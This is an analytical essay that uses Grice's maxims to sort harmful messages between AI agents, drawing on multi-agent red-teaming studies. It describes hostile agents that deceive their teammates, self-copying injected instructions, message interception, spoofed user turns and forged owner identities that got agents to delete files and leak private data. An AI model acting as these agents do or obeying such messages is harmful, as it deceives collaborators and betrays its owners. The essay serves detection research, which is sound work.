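# Grice's maxims as a taxonomy of untrustworthy messages between AI agents

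## Grice's maxims and the difference between breaking them openly and secretly

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, each running on a language model, that work on a task by sending each other messages in ordinary language. The agent that writes a message is the sender, and the agent that reads it is the receiver. Receivers act on what they read, so a single message that is false, evasive, or planted by an attacker can spoil the whole group's work. Anyone who wants to catch such messages needs a way to sort them by what is wrong with them. One candidate is the set of four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) described in the 1960s. These are standards that people expect each other to meet in conversation: be truthful, give the right amount of information, be relevant, and be clear.

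A trust score is a number that estimates how likely a message is to breach a given standard, and a program might compute one for each message before the receiver acts on it. Grice's four maxims can help engineers decide what to measure only if such a program can distinguish breaches of one maxim from breaches of another.

Suppose a coding agent and a testing agent maintain a payroll program. The coding agent rewrites the part that reads dates and asks whether the new date parser is ready to merge into the shared program. The testing agent replies, "The full test suite passed this morning." That is true, but the test log shows that three tests failed in a second run that afternoon, after the coding agent's last edit. The coding agent does not open the log and merges a broken parser. Checking whether the reply was true would not have caught the problem.

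### The cooperative principle and its maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that people who talk to each other usually share a purpose, or at least an accepted direction, and that at any stage some remarks would be out of place. He therefore proposed the cooperative principle, which is that speakers should contribute what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. People can cooperate in this sense even when their further goals conflict. For example, two people may mend a car together while each intends to drive off and strand the other. Jacobs (2016), in *Employing and Exploiting the Presumptions of Communication in Argumentation*, accordingly reads the principle as a demand for rational conduct between people who depend on one another, rather than for helpfulness.

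Under the principle Grice put four categories, with names borrowed from Kant:

- Quantity: be as informative as the current purpose requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to make your contribution true. In particular, do not say what you believe to be false, and do not make claims without adequate evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be perspicuous. Avoid obscure expressions, avoid ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly.

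Grice did not think the maxims were equally secure. He had doubts about the second Quantity maxim, because a speaker who says too much may only be wasting time, though he also noted that extra detail can raise side issues and mislead a hearer who assumes it has a point. He admitted that "be relevant" hides problems he found very hard, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift as a conversation moves on. Manner differs from the other maxims because it concerns how a speaker says something rather than what the speaker says. Grice kept Quality on the list for convenience, but it may not belong there, because perhaps the other maxims start to operate only once the hearer can assume the speaker is being truthful.

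The maxims have counterparts outside conversation. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. If I need sugar for a cake, I do not expect salt, and I do not expect a good book while I am mixing the ingredients. Grice also conceded that he had worded the maxims as though the only purpose of talk were the efficient exchange of information, which is too narrow for human conversation but close to what a coding agent needs from a testing agent.

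### How a receiver gets more than the words

Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it. The listener infers it by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. In one of his examples, a motorist says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The answer would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the motorist infers that the passer-by thinks this.

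The coding agent's inference has the same shape. Written out in full, following Grice's general pattern, it goes like this:

1. The testing agent has written that the full suite passed this morning. The literal meaning covers the morning run and nothing else.
2. The question was about the parser as it stands now.
3. The testing agent is being cooperative, so its reply bears on the question and contains as much as the question requires. *This is the step that assumes cooperation.*
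4. A morning result can answer a question about the present only if nothing has happened since to overturn it. So the testing agent must take the result still to hold.
5. The testing agent can expect the coding agent to work this out, and has added nothing to stop it.
6. The testing agent has therefore implicated that the parser is ready to merge.

Step 3 is the only step the coding agent cannot support from the words, the question or its background knowledge. Without it, the agent knows only what the result was that morning. The sender can also cancel the implicature by adding "but I have not rerun it since your last edit", which contradicts nothing in the original sentence. The difference between saying and implicating matters to anyone judging honesty because a speaker can implicate something false while every word is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan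 asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers "I have to work". If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she has misled Alan but has not lied to him.

The six steps are not a procedure that a program could simply run. Grice insisted that a hearer must be able to work out a conversational implicature by argument, but he also allowed that several explanations may fit the same remark. Jacobs goes further, arguing that the maxims can be used to test a candidate implicature but not to generate one, so the candidates have to come from the reader's own feel for the language.

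Grice first defended step 3 by saying that people do behave this way, an answer he called dull but adequate. They learn to as children, and it is easier to tell the truth than to invent lies. He wanted a stronger argument, that anyone who cares about giving and getting information has reason to follow the maxims, but he was unsure he could supply it. His appeal to childhood habit does not apply to language models, whose habits come from training.

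### Four ways to fail a maxim

By Grice's count a speaker can fail to fulfil a maxim in four ways, and the testing agent could manage all of them.

The testing agent can violate the maxim quietly, as it does in the original reply if it has the afternoon result and withholds it without giving any sign of doing so.

The testing agent can opt out by making plain that it will not cooperate in the way the maxim requires. In Grice's example, a speaker says that his lips are sealed. The agent might similarly write that it has no permission to report on payroll tests.

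An agent can face a clash, where it cannot satisfy one maxim without breaking another. Grice imagines two people planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The questioner needs a more exact answer, but infers that the speaker doesn't know the town and so lacks the evidence to give one. Similarly, a testing agent might answer "No failures so far" because its afternoon run is still going and it lacks the evidence to say more.

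Or it can flout the maxim, which means breaking it so blatantly that the receiver has to notice and look for the point. In Grice's best-known case, a teacher writing a letter for a pupil who wants a philosophy job mentions only the pupil's good English and regular attendance. He obviously knows more, and knows that the readers want more, so they conclude that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. The testing agent's version would be "Well, it compiles." Speakers can flout the other maxims too. Someone who says "X is a fine friend" about a man everyone present knows is a traitor flouts Quality, and the audience takes the opposite meaning. In another of Grice's examples, a guest at a tea party insults an acquaintance, and a second guest replies with a remark about the weather. The second guest is flouting Relation to signal that the first should drop the subject.

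Only the quiet violation tends to mislead, and the derivation above explains why. A sender that opts out tells the receiver to drop step 3. When a sender faces a clash or flouts a maxim, step 3 remains true at a deeper level: the sender is still trying to get something across, and the receiver who reasons from that assumption ends up with what the sender actually thinks. In a quiet violation step 3 is false and the receiver has no sign of it. The receiver then reasons correctly to a wrong conclusion. (Grice's own wording is that the quiet violator will be liable to mislead "in some cases". A sender that is quietly long-winded may do no worse than waste the receiver's time.)

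Whether a breach is open also depends on the receiver. Grice describes two adults who speak obscurely in front of a child so that they understand each other and the child does not. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, makes the general point that a speaker can signal a breach to one hearer and leave others unaware of it. The same words can therefore flout Manner for one receiver without another noticing the breach. A hearer can also misunderstand an open breach by missing the cue, as people sometimes do with irony, but the speaker has not deceived them.

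An online guide from Lancaster University reserves "violate" for secret breaches and contrasts it with "flout", but Grice sometimes uses "violate" for open breaches too. It is safer to call any departure from a maxim a breach, whatever its cause, and to keep "covert violation" for a deliberate breach that the sender hides from the receiver.

An agent can also breach a maxim through honest error. Suppose the afternoon result never reached the testing agent. It sends the same sentence and the coding agent draws the same wrong conclusion, but the testing agent has hidden nothing. The reply still breaches Quantity, because it gives the coding agent less information than it needed, but it is not a covert violation. Quality works differently, because Grice worded its two specific maxims in terms of belief and evidence. A sender that passes on a falsehood it believes on good evidence complies with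 both, while one that guesses breaches the maxim about evidence even if it doesn't mean to deceive. Researchers on human deception make a similar distinction. *I Never Said That!* (Gilbert, 2012), a thesis on how people judge deceptive messages, reports that these researchers generally require the deceiver to act deliberately and intend to mislead. This excludes slips, which aren't deliberate, and open sarcasm, which isn't meant to mislead.

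The honest and deceitful replies are worded identically, so evidence to tell them apart has to come from outside the text, through either an internal signal or an external check. An internal signal is a measurement taken inside a model while it reads or writes a message, such as its activations (the numbers its layers compute) or its attention weights (numbers that set how strongly each earlier word affects the processing of the current one). An external check compares the message with something outside both the conversation and the model, such as a log, a search result or another witness. Here the log would show that the run failed, but it would not, on its own, show whether the testing agent had seen the result before it replied.

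### Deception as covert violation

Grice mentioned misleading only in passing, since his interest was in how people understand each other. In 1992 the communication researcher Steven McCornack applied the maxims to deception. His Information Manipulation Theory defines deceptive messages as covert violations of one or more of the four maxims. Covertly violating Quality is falsification, violating Quantity is omission, violating Relation is misdirection (steering the talk away from the sensitive matter), and violating Manner is equivocation. Gilbert illustrates the role of secrecy with the sentence "that class makes me sick". A bored student who says this is openly exaggerating and deceives nobody, but a student who says it while faking an illness to get out of the class is covertly violating Quality.

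Jacobs, Dawson and Brashers (1996) criticised the theory for leaving out the receiver. They argued that breaking a maxim does not deceive unless the receiver ends up with a false belief, and that for every maxim except Quality, the receiver must make an inference to reach that belief. When the testing agent omits the afternoon run, for example, the false belief comes from the coding agent's own inference at steps 4 to 6. McCornack and colleagues (1996), in *Speaking of Information Manipulation*, answered that their critics had misread Grice. They also reanalysed the critics' data and found it inconsistent with the premise that all deception comes down to false implicatures about Quality. As Gilbert summarises the reply, their theory was about how deceivers build messages and never claimed to cover how targets perceive them. That is a fair defence of the theory's scope, but it means that the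 theory classifies what senders do, while a detector on the receiving side must also account for what receivers infer.

In 1992, McCornack and four colleagues published the original test of whether people regard all four kinds of violation as dishonest. Participants read about a situation and a reply to it, then rated the reply for honesty. They rated replies that broke a maxim as less honest than those that did not. Hubbell (1997), in *Sex and Gender Differences*, gives the order of the violations from most to least honest as Quantity (omission), Manner, Relation and Quality (outright falsehood). All the situations in the 1992 test concerned infidelity, which is a narrow base for a general theory. Hubbell, whose thesis McCornack supervised, tried another kind of situation and found the same order among both men and women.

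A replication in Hong Kong with 310 participants had more mixed results. The researchers expected cultural differences in social roles to matter and predicted that only falsification would count as deceptive everywhere, but their participants rated both falsification and misdirection as deceptive. Yet scores on all four dimensions correlated with the deception ratings, so participants who found a reply incomplete or unclear also tended to find it more deceptive. The researchers suggested that people in Hong Kong and the United States may differ more over what counts as a covert violation than over whether the maxims apply.

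Gilbert's own experiment, with 167 students in Hawaii, makes the ranking even less clear. It used the honesty scale from the 1992 study, which runs from 4 to 28. Fully honest replies averaged 24.21 and falsified ones 6.14, while omission (10.92), equivocation (11.00) and misdirection (11.26) were statistically indistinguishable. One of the two situations concerned whether a student called Pam had done her share of joint work, so infidelity was not the only thing that changed between the studies. The finding that falsehood is rated less honest than everything else looks solid, but the ranking of omission, equivocation and misdirection does not.

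The experimenters had told participants the facts, an advantage no receiver has, so participants judged each breach as if they had already checked the message against an outside source. The thesis *Deception, trust, and credibility*, which moved the question to negotiation, states explicitly that people see violations of the maxims as dishonest when they know the ground truth. These results don't show that a reader can spot an omission from the message alone.

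*Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (Morrison et al., 2026), the first formal test of the theory's second version, examined how often deceivers use each kind of violation. In two datasets from two institutions, violations of Quality, which observers condemn most, were more frequent in human deceptive messages than violations of Manner, which were more frequent than violations of Relation. The more trouble a piece of information would cause people in context, the more likely they were to falsify it.

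### Whether four is the right number

Gilbert wrote each deceptive reply to break one maxim, then asked participants which maxims it broke. Participants rated the misdirecting reply worse on Quantity and Manner than on Relation, the maxim it was meant to break. They rated the omitting reply slightly worse on Manner than on Quantity, its intended maxim. The replies may have been badly made, but the maxims themselves may also overlap. Schwellenbach cites Grice's later remark that they seem less independent of one another than his layout suggests, with Relation and Quantity especially entangled and all the others depending on Quality.

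Several linguists have therefore regrouped them. Laurence Horn reduced the list to two opposing principles: say as much as possible (from the first Quantity maxim), and say no more than necessary (from the second Quantity maxim, Relation and Manner). He treats Quality as a separate precondition. Stephen Levinson has three principles, which Jacobs sets out: what a speaker leaves unsaid is not the case (from the first Quantity maxim), a simple expression stands for the typical situation (from the second), and an unusual expression signals an unusual situation (from Manner). Levinson leaves Quality and Relation aside. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replace the maxims with a single presumption of relevance: the message is worth the effort of processing it, and is the most relevant one that the speaker's abilities and preferences allow. Schwellenbach instead defends the four maxims as independent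 and adds a fifth, social conformity.

These proposals are mostly attempts to find the smallest set of principles from which a hearer could derive what a speaker means. Having few principles is not much of an advantage when sorting faulty messages. Under Horn's scheme, an irrelevant reply, a padded one and a muddled one would all break the same principle, though the testing agent would have to repair each one differently. Jacobs says he has no great stake in which formulation one prefers, but he picks Grice's for a similar reason. It keeps truthfulness, informativeness, relevance and clarity separate, and ties each to the purpose of the exchange.

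## What harmful messages between AI agents look like, sorted by maxim

Since 2024, researchers have sabotaged multi-agent systems in many ways to measure how much harm a bad message can do. A bad message that makes a claim usually violates one or two of Grice's maxims. The maxims fit much less well when the message gives an order or comes from someone other than the apparent sender.

### One hostile agent, four kinds of message

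Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, placed one hostile agent in a team running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent had to do damage while staying fluent and in its assigned role. It used one of four strategies, which match Grice's maxims fairly closely even though Xie and colleagues did not build them around Grice:

- It states a falsehood as common knowledge. In one example the agent recommends a software library that does not exist, its colleagues adopt it, and the finished program fails. This breaches Quality.
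- It changes the question. The user asks for a solution to one coding problem, the agent steers the discussion to a neighbouring one, and the team hands in a sound answer to the wrong problem. This breaches Relation.
- It argues for a worse option, playing down the alternatives and citing only part of the evidence. In the example, the team writes a program so full of error handling that it is hard to maintain. This is mainly omission, a breach of Quantity, though the agent also breaches Quality if it calls its option the best one.
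- It raises side issues and asks for more checks. This is padding, which breaches Quantity and also Manner's demand for brevity.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a team of equals with no hostile agent solved 84%. A hostile agent that changed the question cut that to 51%, while one that told falsehoods cut it to 55% and one that argued for only one side cut it to 74%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, falsehoods did more damage than changing the question, cutting the score from 96% to 67% rather than 89%. People in the honesty studies rated outright falsehood as clearly the worst breach, but it does not always do the most damage.

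Padding mainly raised the cost of the discussions and hardly affected accuracy. The HumanEval score fell to 77%, but each score is based on only 100 questions, so a gap of that size could be chance. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the padded discussions used 68% more tokens, the word fragments that model providers charge for. Anyone who checked only the team's final answers would miss this increase.

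### Planted falsehoods

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave six GPT-4o-mini agents 153 statements to mark true or false, and told one agent to spread wrong answers. Its neighbours saw an ordinary answer with a reason attached. Over ten rounds, the agents read their neighbours' answers and could revise their own. In the worst-hit layout, which Yu and colleagues call a star, the accuracy of the five honest agents fell from 95.0% to 66.8%. On multi-step maths problems, accuracy in the same layout fell by only about two points. One likely reason is that an agent can rework a sum but can check a fact only against its memory.

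When a colleague's confident false claim led an honest agent to change its answer, the agent passed the falsehood on. Grice's wording doesn't specify whether a colleague's confident word counts as adequate evidence, so it is unclear whether the agent breached Quality.

Bias and harmful content barely spread in the same networks. Honest agents still recognised stereotypes as biased at least 99.6% of the time. In a test with GPT-3.5, one normal agent surrounded by five hostile ones produced almost nothing harmful. Yu and colleagues credit the models' safety training, which teaches them to reject such content. Models have no comparable way to recognise an ordinary false statement.

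These models are now old, but falsehoods have kept working on newer ones. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports significant harm from planted misinformation in all three layouts it tested with DeepSeek-V3. In *Colosseum* (2026), hostile agents in a meeting-scheduling task kept repeating that one colleague was away all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of liars, but the group's scheduling result often suffered less. When each liar picked a different victim, fewer agents believed the claims but the schedule got worse, so the number of agents a falsehood convinces is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

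Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, some on GPT-5-class models, each acted for a different person. The testers induced one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some added their own details, for example that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". They had no evidence for these details, so they breached the second Quality maxim, whatever they intended.

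### Errors in the work itself

Agents also send each other work, such as code. Faulty code breaches Quality even though it is not a false statement, just as handing a cook salt breaches it in Grice's example, where the cook needs sugar.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces such errors in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role description so that it does its normal job with subtle mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and adds errors to its finished messages, by default in a fifth of the lines. Either way, the receiver gets plausible work from a fellow agent. The sender is told to make the errors under AutoTransform but isn't told about them under AutoInject.

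With GPT-4o, the knowing saboteur did more harm, cutting average performance by 18.2%, compared with 11.3% for inserted errors. With the older GPT-3.5, the two did similar harm (11.4% and 12.1%), partly because the saboteur tended to lose track of its instruction to make mistakes and follow its colleagues' corrections instead. Similarly, the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' lying agent rose by about 36 points in the second round and settled near 50%, the level expected from guessing. The weaker models were therefore bad at keeping up a covert violation, and the GPT-4o result suggests that stronger models are better at it.

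Code generation lost the most (22.6%) and translation the least (4.7%). A breach in one message doesn't necessarily harm the group, since a few inserted errors improved results, by up to 12.1% in a system where two agents debate before a judge.

The damage also depends on which agents read which others' messages, though studies seem to disagree about how. Huang and colleagues found that performance fell most, by 23.7%, in systems arranged as a chain, and by 5.5% in those with a supervising agent. In the fact-checking test by Yu and colleagues, the chain was the safest layout. The difference may come from what they measured. Yu and colleagues averaged the answers of all the honest agents, many of them several steps from the liar, whereas in a chain that produces one final result, that result has passed through the faulty agent. In a post about *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*,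 a more recent study of networks of web-based agents, the researchers say they expected layout to affect damage in the same direction across settings. They found that it didn't and could not fully explain why, so a damage figure from one system should not be applied to another.

### Replaced messages and instructions that spread

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests the Agent-in-the-Middle attack on GPT-4o agents. The attacker intercepts every message sent to one agent and substitutes its own text. In the paper's example, a colleague has correctly analysed a biology question, but the victim receives a warning not to help because the question is risky. The attacker's message breaches Quality because the reason it gives is false, and Quantity because it omits the analysis the victim needed.

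The attacker's attempts to make the whole system refuse its task succeeded more than 80% of the time in 23 of 32 test settings. In Grice's terms, the system opts out when its final answer is "I cannot assist." This stops the work without deceiving anyone about whether the system will help.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack in which an instruction spreads from agent to agent. An agent reads a document containing the hidden instruction and copies it into its next message. The receiver expects something like a summary but gets text telling it to drop its own task, do something else and pass the text on. The message breaches Relation, because the new task has nothing to do with the old one, and Quantity, because the summary is missing. In a simulated town of 50 agents who met in random pairs, the instruction died out unless the text also raised its own importance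 rating in the agents' memories, in which case it reached everyone in about 11 turns.

Measurements from 2026 show the problem persists beyond those models. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that self-copying instructions succeeded 63% of the time across five models on a widely used type of agent platform. The platform's built-in isolation stopped the spread completely, but operators rarely switch it on. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) covers 14 routes for planting instructions in a six-agent system. Attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's design cut that to 4.2%.

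The table below sorts these messages by the maxim they breach. A sender counts as knowing about a breach if its instructions, or the material it has when writing, reveal the breach.

| Message | Maxim breached | Does the sender know? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood from an agent told to mislead | Quality | Yes |
| The same falsehood, passed on by an agent that believed it | Quality, if the agent lacked good evidence | No |
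| Invented support for an accusation | Quality | Unclear |
| Errors from an agent with a sabotaged role description (AutoTransform) | Quality | Yes |
| Errors inserted after the sender wrote the message (AutoInject) | Quality | No |
| One-sided case for a worse option | Quantity (omission), sometimes Quality | Yes |
| Shift to a different question | Relation | Yes |
| Needless detail and checks | Quantity (padding) and Manner | Yes |
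| Message replaced in transit (Agent-in-the-Middle) | Quality and Quantity (omission) | The apparent sender does not; the attacker does |
| Instruction that copies itself | Relation and Quantity (omission) | It knows what it sends, but may take the instruction for a legitimate one |

Manner appears only once in the table, alongside padding. None of these attacks relies on obscurity alone, perhaps because an attacker usually needs the receiver to understand the message. The sorting is also less clean than it looks in the table, since an agent that changes the question can stay close enough to the topic to seem relevant.

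### Forged senders

Some impersonation happens in the text of a message. One attack in *TAMAS* (2025), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, adds a phrase such as "As requested by the admin..." to a request. If the admin made no such request, the phrase is false and breaches Quality.

A forged sender name is different because the text of the message contains no false claim. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a test in which a person changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent checked the underlying user ID and refused. In a new channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents often judge identity from role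 descriptions and the course of the conversation, and their messages usually include no cryptographic proof of origin.

Classifying impersonation as a breach of Quality doesn't help a detector that reads the message, because the real owner could have sent exactly the same words. The classification may still be right as philosophy, since an impersonator arguably implicates "I am your owner", which is false.

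Better models have not removed this weakness. In earlier tests in a simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found GPT-4o and two smaller models highly vulnerable to planted instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune. But in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested text that looks and reads like a new user message but sits inside a tool's output, such as an email the agent had opened. To account for ordinary refusals, they compared how often each model carried out the same harmful tasks when the real user asked. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the user's requests and 47.8% of the spoofed ones. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished them somewhat, carrying out 65.5% of the user's requests and 43.2% of the spoofed ones.

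Another, simpler test used everyday tasks such as forwarding an email, with the user's tasks and the attacker's drawn from the same pool. The impostor succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The attacker could insert any characters, including ones some real tools would filter out, and the text came from a tool, not another agent. The result still matters for sorting messages because, with a shared pool, no one could identify the forged request by the type of task.

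A model's activations may still help. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, to flag tool output that the model was treating as the user's words. Such a probe can detect when a model mistakes the channel a message came through, but proving who sent the message requires an external check.

### Commands

Grice's Quality maxims, as he worded them, do not apply to commands, because a command is neither true nor false. Yet commands do much of the harm in these attacks. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns against letting one agent's message become "an unverified control signal" for others.

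In another of Microsoft Research's platform tests, one agent received a message inviting it to a relay game. To play, the agent had to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' owners paid for. It was short, clear and orderly, and apart from the description of the task as a game, it contained hardly any claims that could be false.

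Grice's maxims can reasonably be applied to commands. He meant the cooperative principle to cover joint action as well as talk, and he said his scheme should be widened to include talk that directs what others do. On that view, a command breaches Relation if it does not serve the shared purpose.

The Agent-in-the-Middle tests give this some support. One target was ChatDev, which simulates a software company and fixes the goal and expected output of each phase of work. The attacker wanted the finished program to contain a function that scans the user's files. Instructions to add it never worked when they reached the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but worked between 45% and 69% of the time when they reached the chief technology officer or the programmer, who take part in the coding. A clearly stated purpose may have helped to keep irrelevant commands out, but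 the chief executive and chief product officer also had no part in the coding, which may explain the result instead.

But this reply works only if the agents share a purpose. The agents on Microsoft's platform represented different people and had no common task, so the only purpose to judge the relay game against was the game's own. Even when agents do share a task, one of them can send a command that serves the task but that it has no authority to give. Suppose the testing agent writes, "Merge the parser now," in an exchange about merging. The message is relevant, brief and clear, but if only the owner of the payroll program may approve a merge, the problem is that the order came from the testing agent.

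The cooperative principle can therefore rule out irrelevant commands, but it does not determine who may give commands. Trust scores based on Grice's work can have the same gap. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores messages on six dimensions inspired by the principle: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of writing. None of these concerns the sender's identity or authority.

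### A harmful reply that keeps every maxim

In a third Microsoft test, three fake accounts with official-sounding names wrote to an agent about an audit that did not exist, each naming the other two as fellow auditors. Those messages plainly breached Quality. But the private information leaked through the agent's reply, which named five people or agents it had exchanged direct messages with, summarised each conversation, and gave timestamps and message counts. The reply was true, answered the question, gave as much detail as the auditors wanted, and was well organised.

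The victim disclosed no more than the exchange, as it understood it, required, so it did not breach Quantity. The agent's owner had a reason to object but was not part of the conversation, and Grice's maxims concern what speakers owe to the people they are talking to.

Messages can also cause harm without deception. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board*, reports that agents that hacked the company Hugging Face had passed one another ways of breaking into software. If such a message is accurate, relevant, complete and clear, the sender and receiver are cooperating as Grice described, and the harm falls on someone else.

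## Whether the four maxims mark four separate kinds of failure

Four of the ten kinds of message in the table above breach two maxims at once. Attackers may be combining tricks, or the maxims may overlap, so that a single fault breaches both. If the maxims mark separate failures, a detector can have a separate part for each, and the receiver can learn what is wrong from which part responds, but if they overlap, the four scores may all measure the same thing.

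Two studies from 2026 use all four maxims, one to predict how a cooperative team will fail and the other to detect deception.

### A building task with private views

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, had language models work together to build simulated Lego structures on a three-by-three grid, up to three layers high. Three agents act as directors, and each has a private view of one side of the finished structure. A fourth agent, the builder, can't see the finished structure but is the only one that can place or remove blocks. All four can see the board. On each turn the directors send instructions, and the builder acts on one of them or asks for clarification. A move fails if it breaks the rules, for example by placing a block with nothing underneath. A game lasts 20 turns.

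The main difficulty is communication. A GPT-5.4-mini builder that worked alone and saw all three views finished with 93% of the blocks in place. When directors had to give the instructions, that fell to 46%, even though every agent could still see every view. With private views, all-GPT-5.4-mini teams improved on the starting board by at most about 8 percentage points.

VanderHoeven and colleagues call a message fully actionable if the builder can act on it and the action fits what the director sees. Write U for the set of facts the message states, D for the facts in the director's private view, and B for the facts already true of the board. Their theorem sets two conditions:

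- Admissibility: U ⊆ D and U ⊄ B. Everything the message states is true of the director's view, and at least some of it is not yet on the board.
- Recoverability: |U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D ∖ B)| = 1. The top of the fraction counts what the message gets right. The bottom counts everything it states plus everything that still needs saying.

According to the theorem, a message meets both conditions exactly when it keeps all four maxims. A breach of Quality fails the first half of admissibility, and a breach of Relation fails the second. Omission, padding and ambiguity reduce the fraction below 1. VanderHoeven and colleagues therefore predict two kinds of failure. Breaches of Quality and Relation leave the builder no valid action, however capable it is, while breaches of Quantity and Manner leave a valid action that is hard to recover, though a better builder will recover it more often.

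Suppose a director's wall has four blocks, one of which is already on the board, and each block counts as one fact. A message that names two of the three missing blocks scores 2/3. A message that names all three and adds a block not in the director's view scores 3/4.

### Where the definitions run together

The message with the extra block also fails admissibility, because it states something outside D. This overlap follows from the paper's definitions, which treat both padding and a breach of Quality as stating something outside D. The paper also treats an ambiguous message as stating everything in all of its readings, so an unintended reading does damage only if it goes outside D, in which case the message again fails admissibility.

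The fraction can fall below 1 only if the message states something outside D, which already breaches Quality, or leaves out something in D ∖ B. Of the faults that the theorem assigns to Quantity and Manner, omission is therefore the only one that its mathematics separates from falsehood.

The definitions of padding and omission also differ from the ordinary ones. A director is not penalized for repeating what everyone can see on the board. VanderHoeven and colleagues allow this on purpose, since mentioning a block that is already there can help the builder place the next one. Omission is very easy to commit because a message must state everything the director has not yet said, even though the builder can place only one block per turn. A sensible opening instruction that names one of six missing blocks therefore scores 1/6.

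VanderHoeven and colleagues accept some of this overlap. In their appendix, they call Manner and Quantity "extensionally identical" under the recoverability condition and argue that extreme breaches of Quantity turn into breaches of Quality or Manner. They also give a second version of the theorem, which concerns what the builder learns. In this version, a message must change the builder's beliefs about the world and reduce its uncertainty about the goal. Breaches of Quality fail the first requirement, while breaches of the other three maxims fail the second. Relation was paired with Quality in the first version but is now grouped with Quantity and Manner, so the maxims divide into two pairs only in the first version.

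The second version also assumes that the builder treats a false message as uninformative. A builder that assumes the director is cooperative will instead change its beliefs in the wrong direction.

### What happened when directors broke each maxim

VanderHoeven and colleagues tested the predictions with five directors: GPT-5.4-mini and four versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Three of the Qwen versions had extra training on examples of useful instructions. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini took turns as the builder.

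No sender in the study was hostile. Every director wanted the structure finished, and the breaches were mistakes. The paper calls these mistakes "flouting", but Grice used that word for open breaches.

The study measures most breaches only by proxy. The table lists each proxy and the main result for each builder.

| Maxim | What counted as a breach | GPT-4.1-mini builder | GPT-5.4-mini builder |
|---|---|---|---|
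| Quality | Wrong colour, size or layer, according to a model judge | Correlation between correct details and move score: 0.062, p < 0.001 | 0.068, p < 0.001 |
| Relation | Instruction from a director whose wall is already complete | Successful moves fall from 73.1% to 48.1%, p ≈ 0.031 | From 82.1% to 65.1%, p ≈ 0.007 |
| Quantity | Longer message | Correlation between length and failed moves: −0.074, p ≈ 0.007 | −0.022, p ≈ 0.428 |
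| Manner | Two instructions in one turn (block removals only) | Successful moves fall from 100% to 98.1%, p ≈ 0.374 | Rise from 98.7% to 98.9%, p ≈ 0.701 |

The Quality result is reliable but small. Getting the block's size right seemed to matter most, perhaps because a large block fills two cells.

The Relation result is much bigger. It compares turns on which the builder followed a director whose wall was finished with turns on which it followed someone else. But the builder chose whom to follow, and it may have followed the director with the finished wall when the other instructions were poor. The proxy also mixes Relation with Quality, because a director that asks for a new block on a finished wall is asking for something that is not in its view, which breaches Quality under the theorem's definition.

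The Quantity result looks wrong. According to the paper's main text, overlong messages made the weaker builder fail more often (p ≈ 0.007). But the correlation in the appendix is −0.074, which means that longer messages failed slightly *less* often. Over the roughly 1,350 messages in that comparison, a correlation of this size has a p-value of about 0.007, so the two figures seem to describe the same test. The Qwen model without extra training sometimes wrote 600-word messages, while GPT-5.4-mini never exceeded 44 words. Qwen's longer messages did fail more often, but the correlation (0.105) was not statistically significant.

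Length is a weak proxy in any case, because a long message may be no longer than it needs to be. The shortest messages were not reliably worse than the others either, and VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that a short message fails because of the particular fact it lacks. The study did not measure omission directly, which is hard to do because nothing in the text marks a missing fact.

Breaches of Manner had no detectable effect. The stronger builder handled double instructions slightly better than the weaker one, but that difference was not significant either (p ≈ 0.192). This is good evidence that current models can choose between two instructions. We can infer little from it about obscure wording, because both instructions may be clear, and the extra one could equally be called padding.

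VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that breaches of Quality harm teams most, followed by breaches of Relation, Quantity and Manner. But they rank the maxims by statistical significance, which depends on the number of cases as well as the damage. The Quality test drew on well over a thousand moves, whereas the Relation test compared five pairs of averages. Relation also shows the only large drop in the table. The order of harm is therefore unsettled, and Quantity's third place has no real support.

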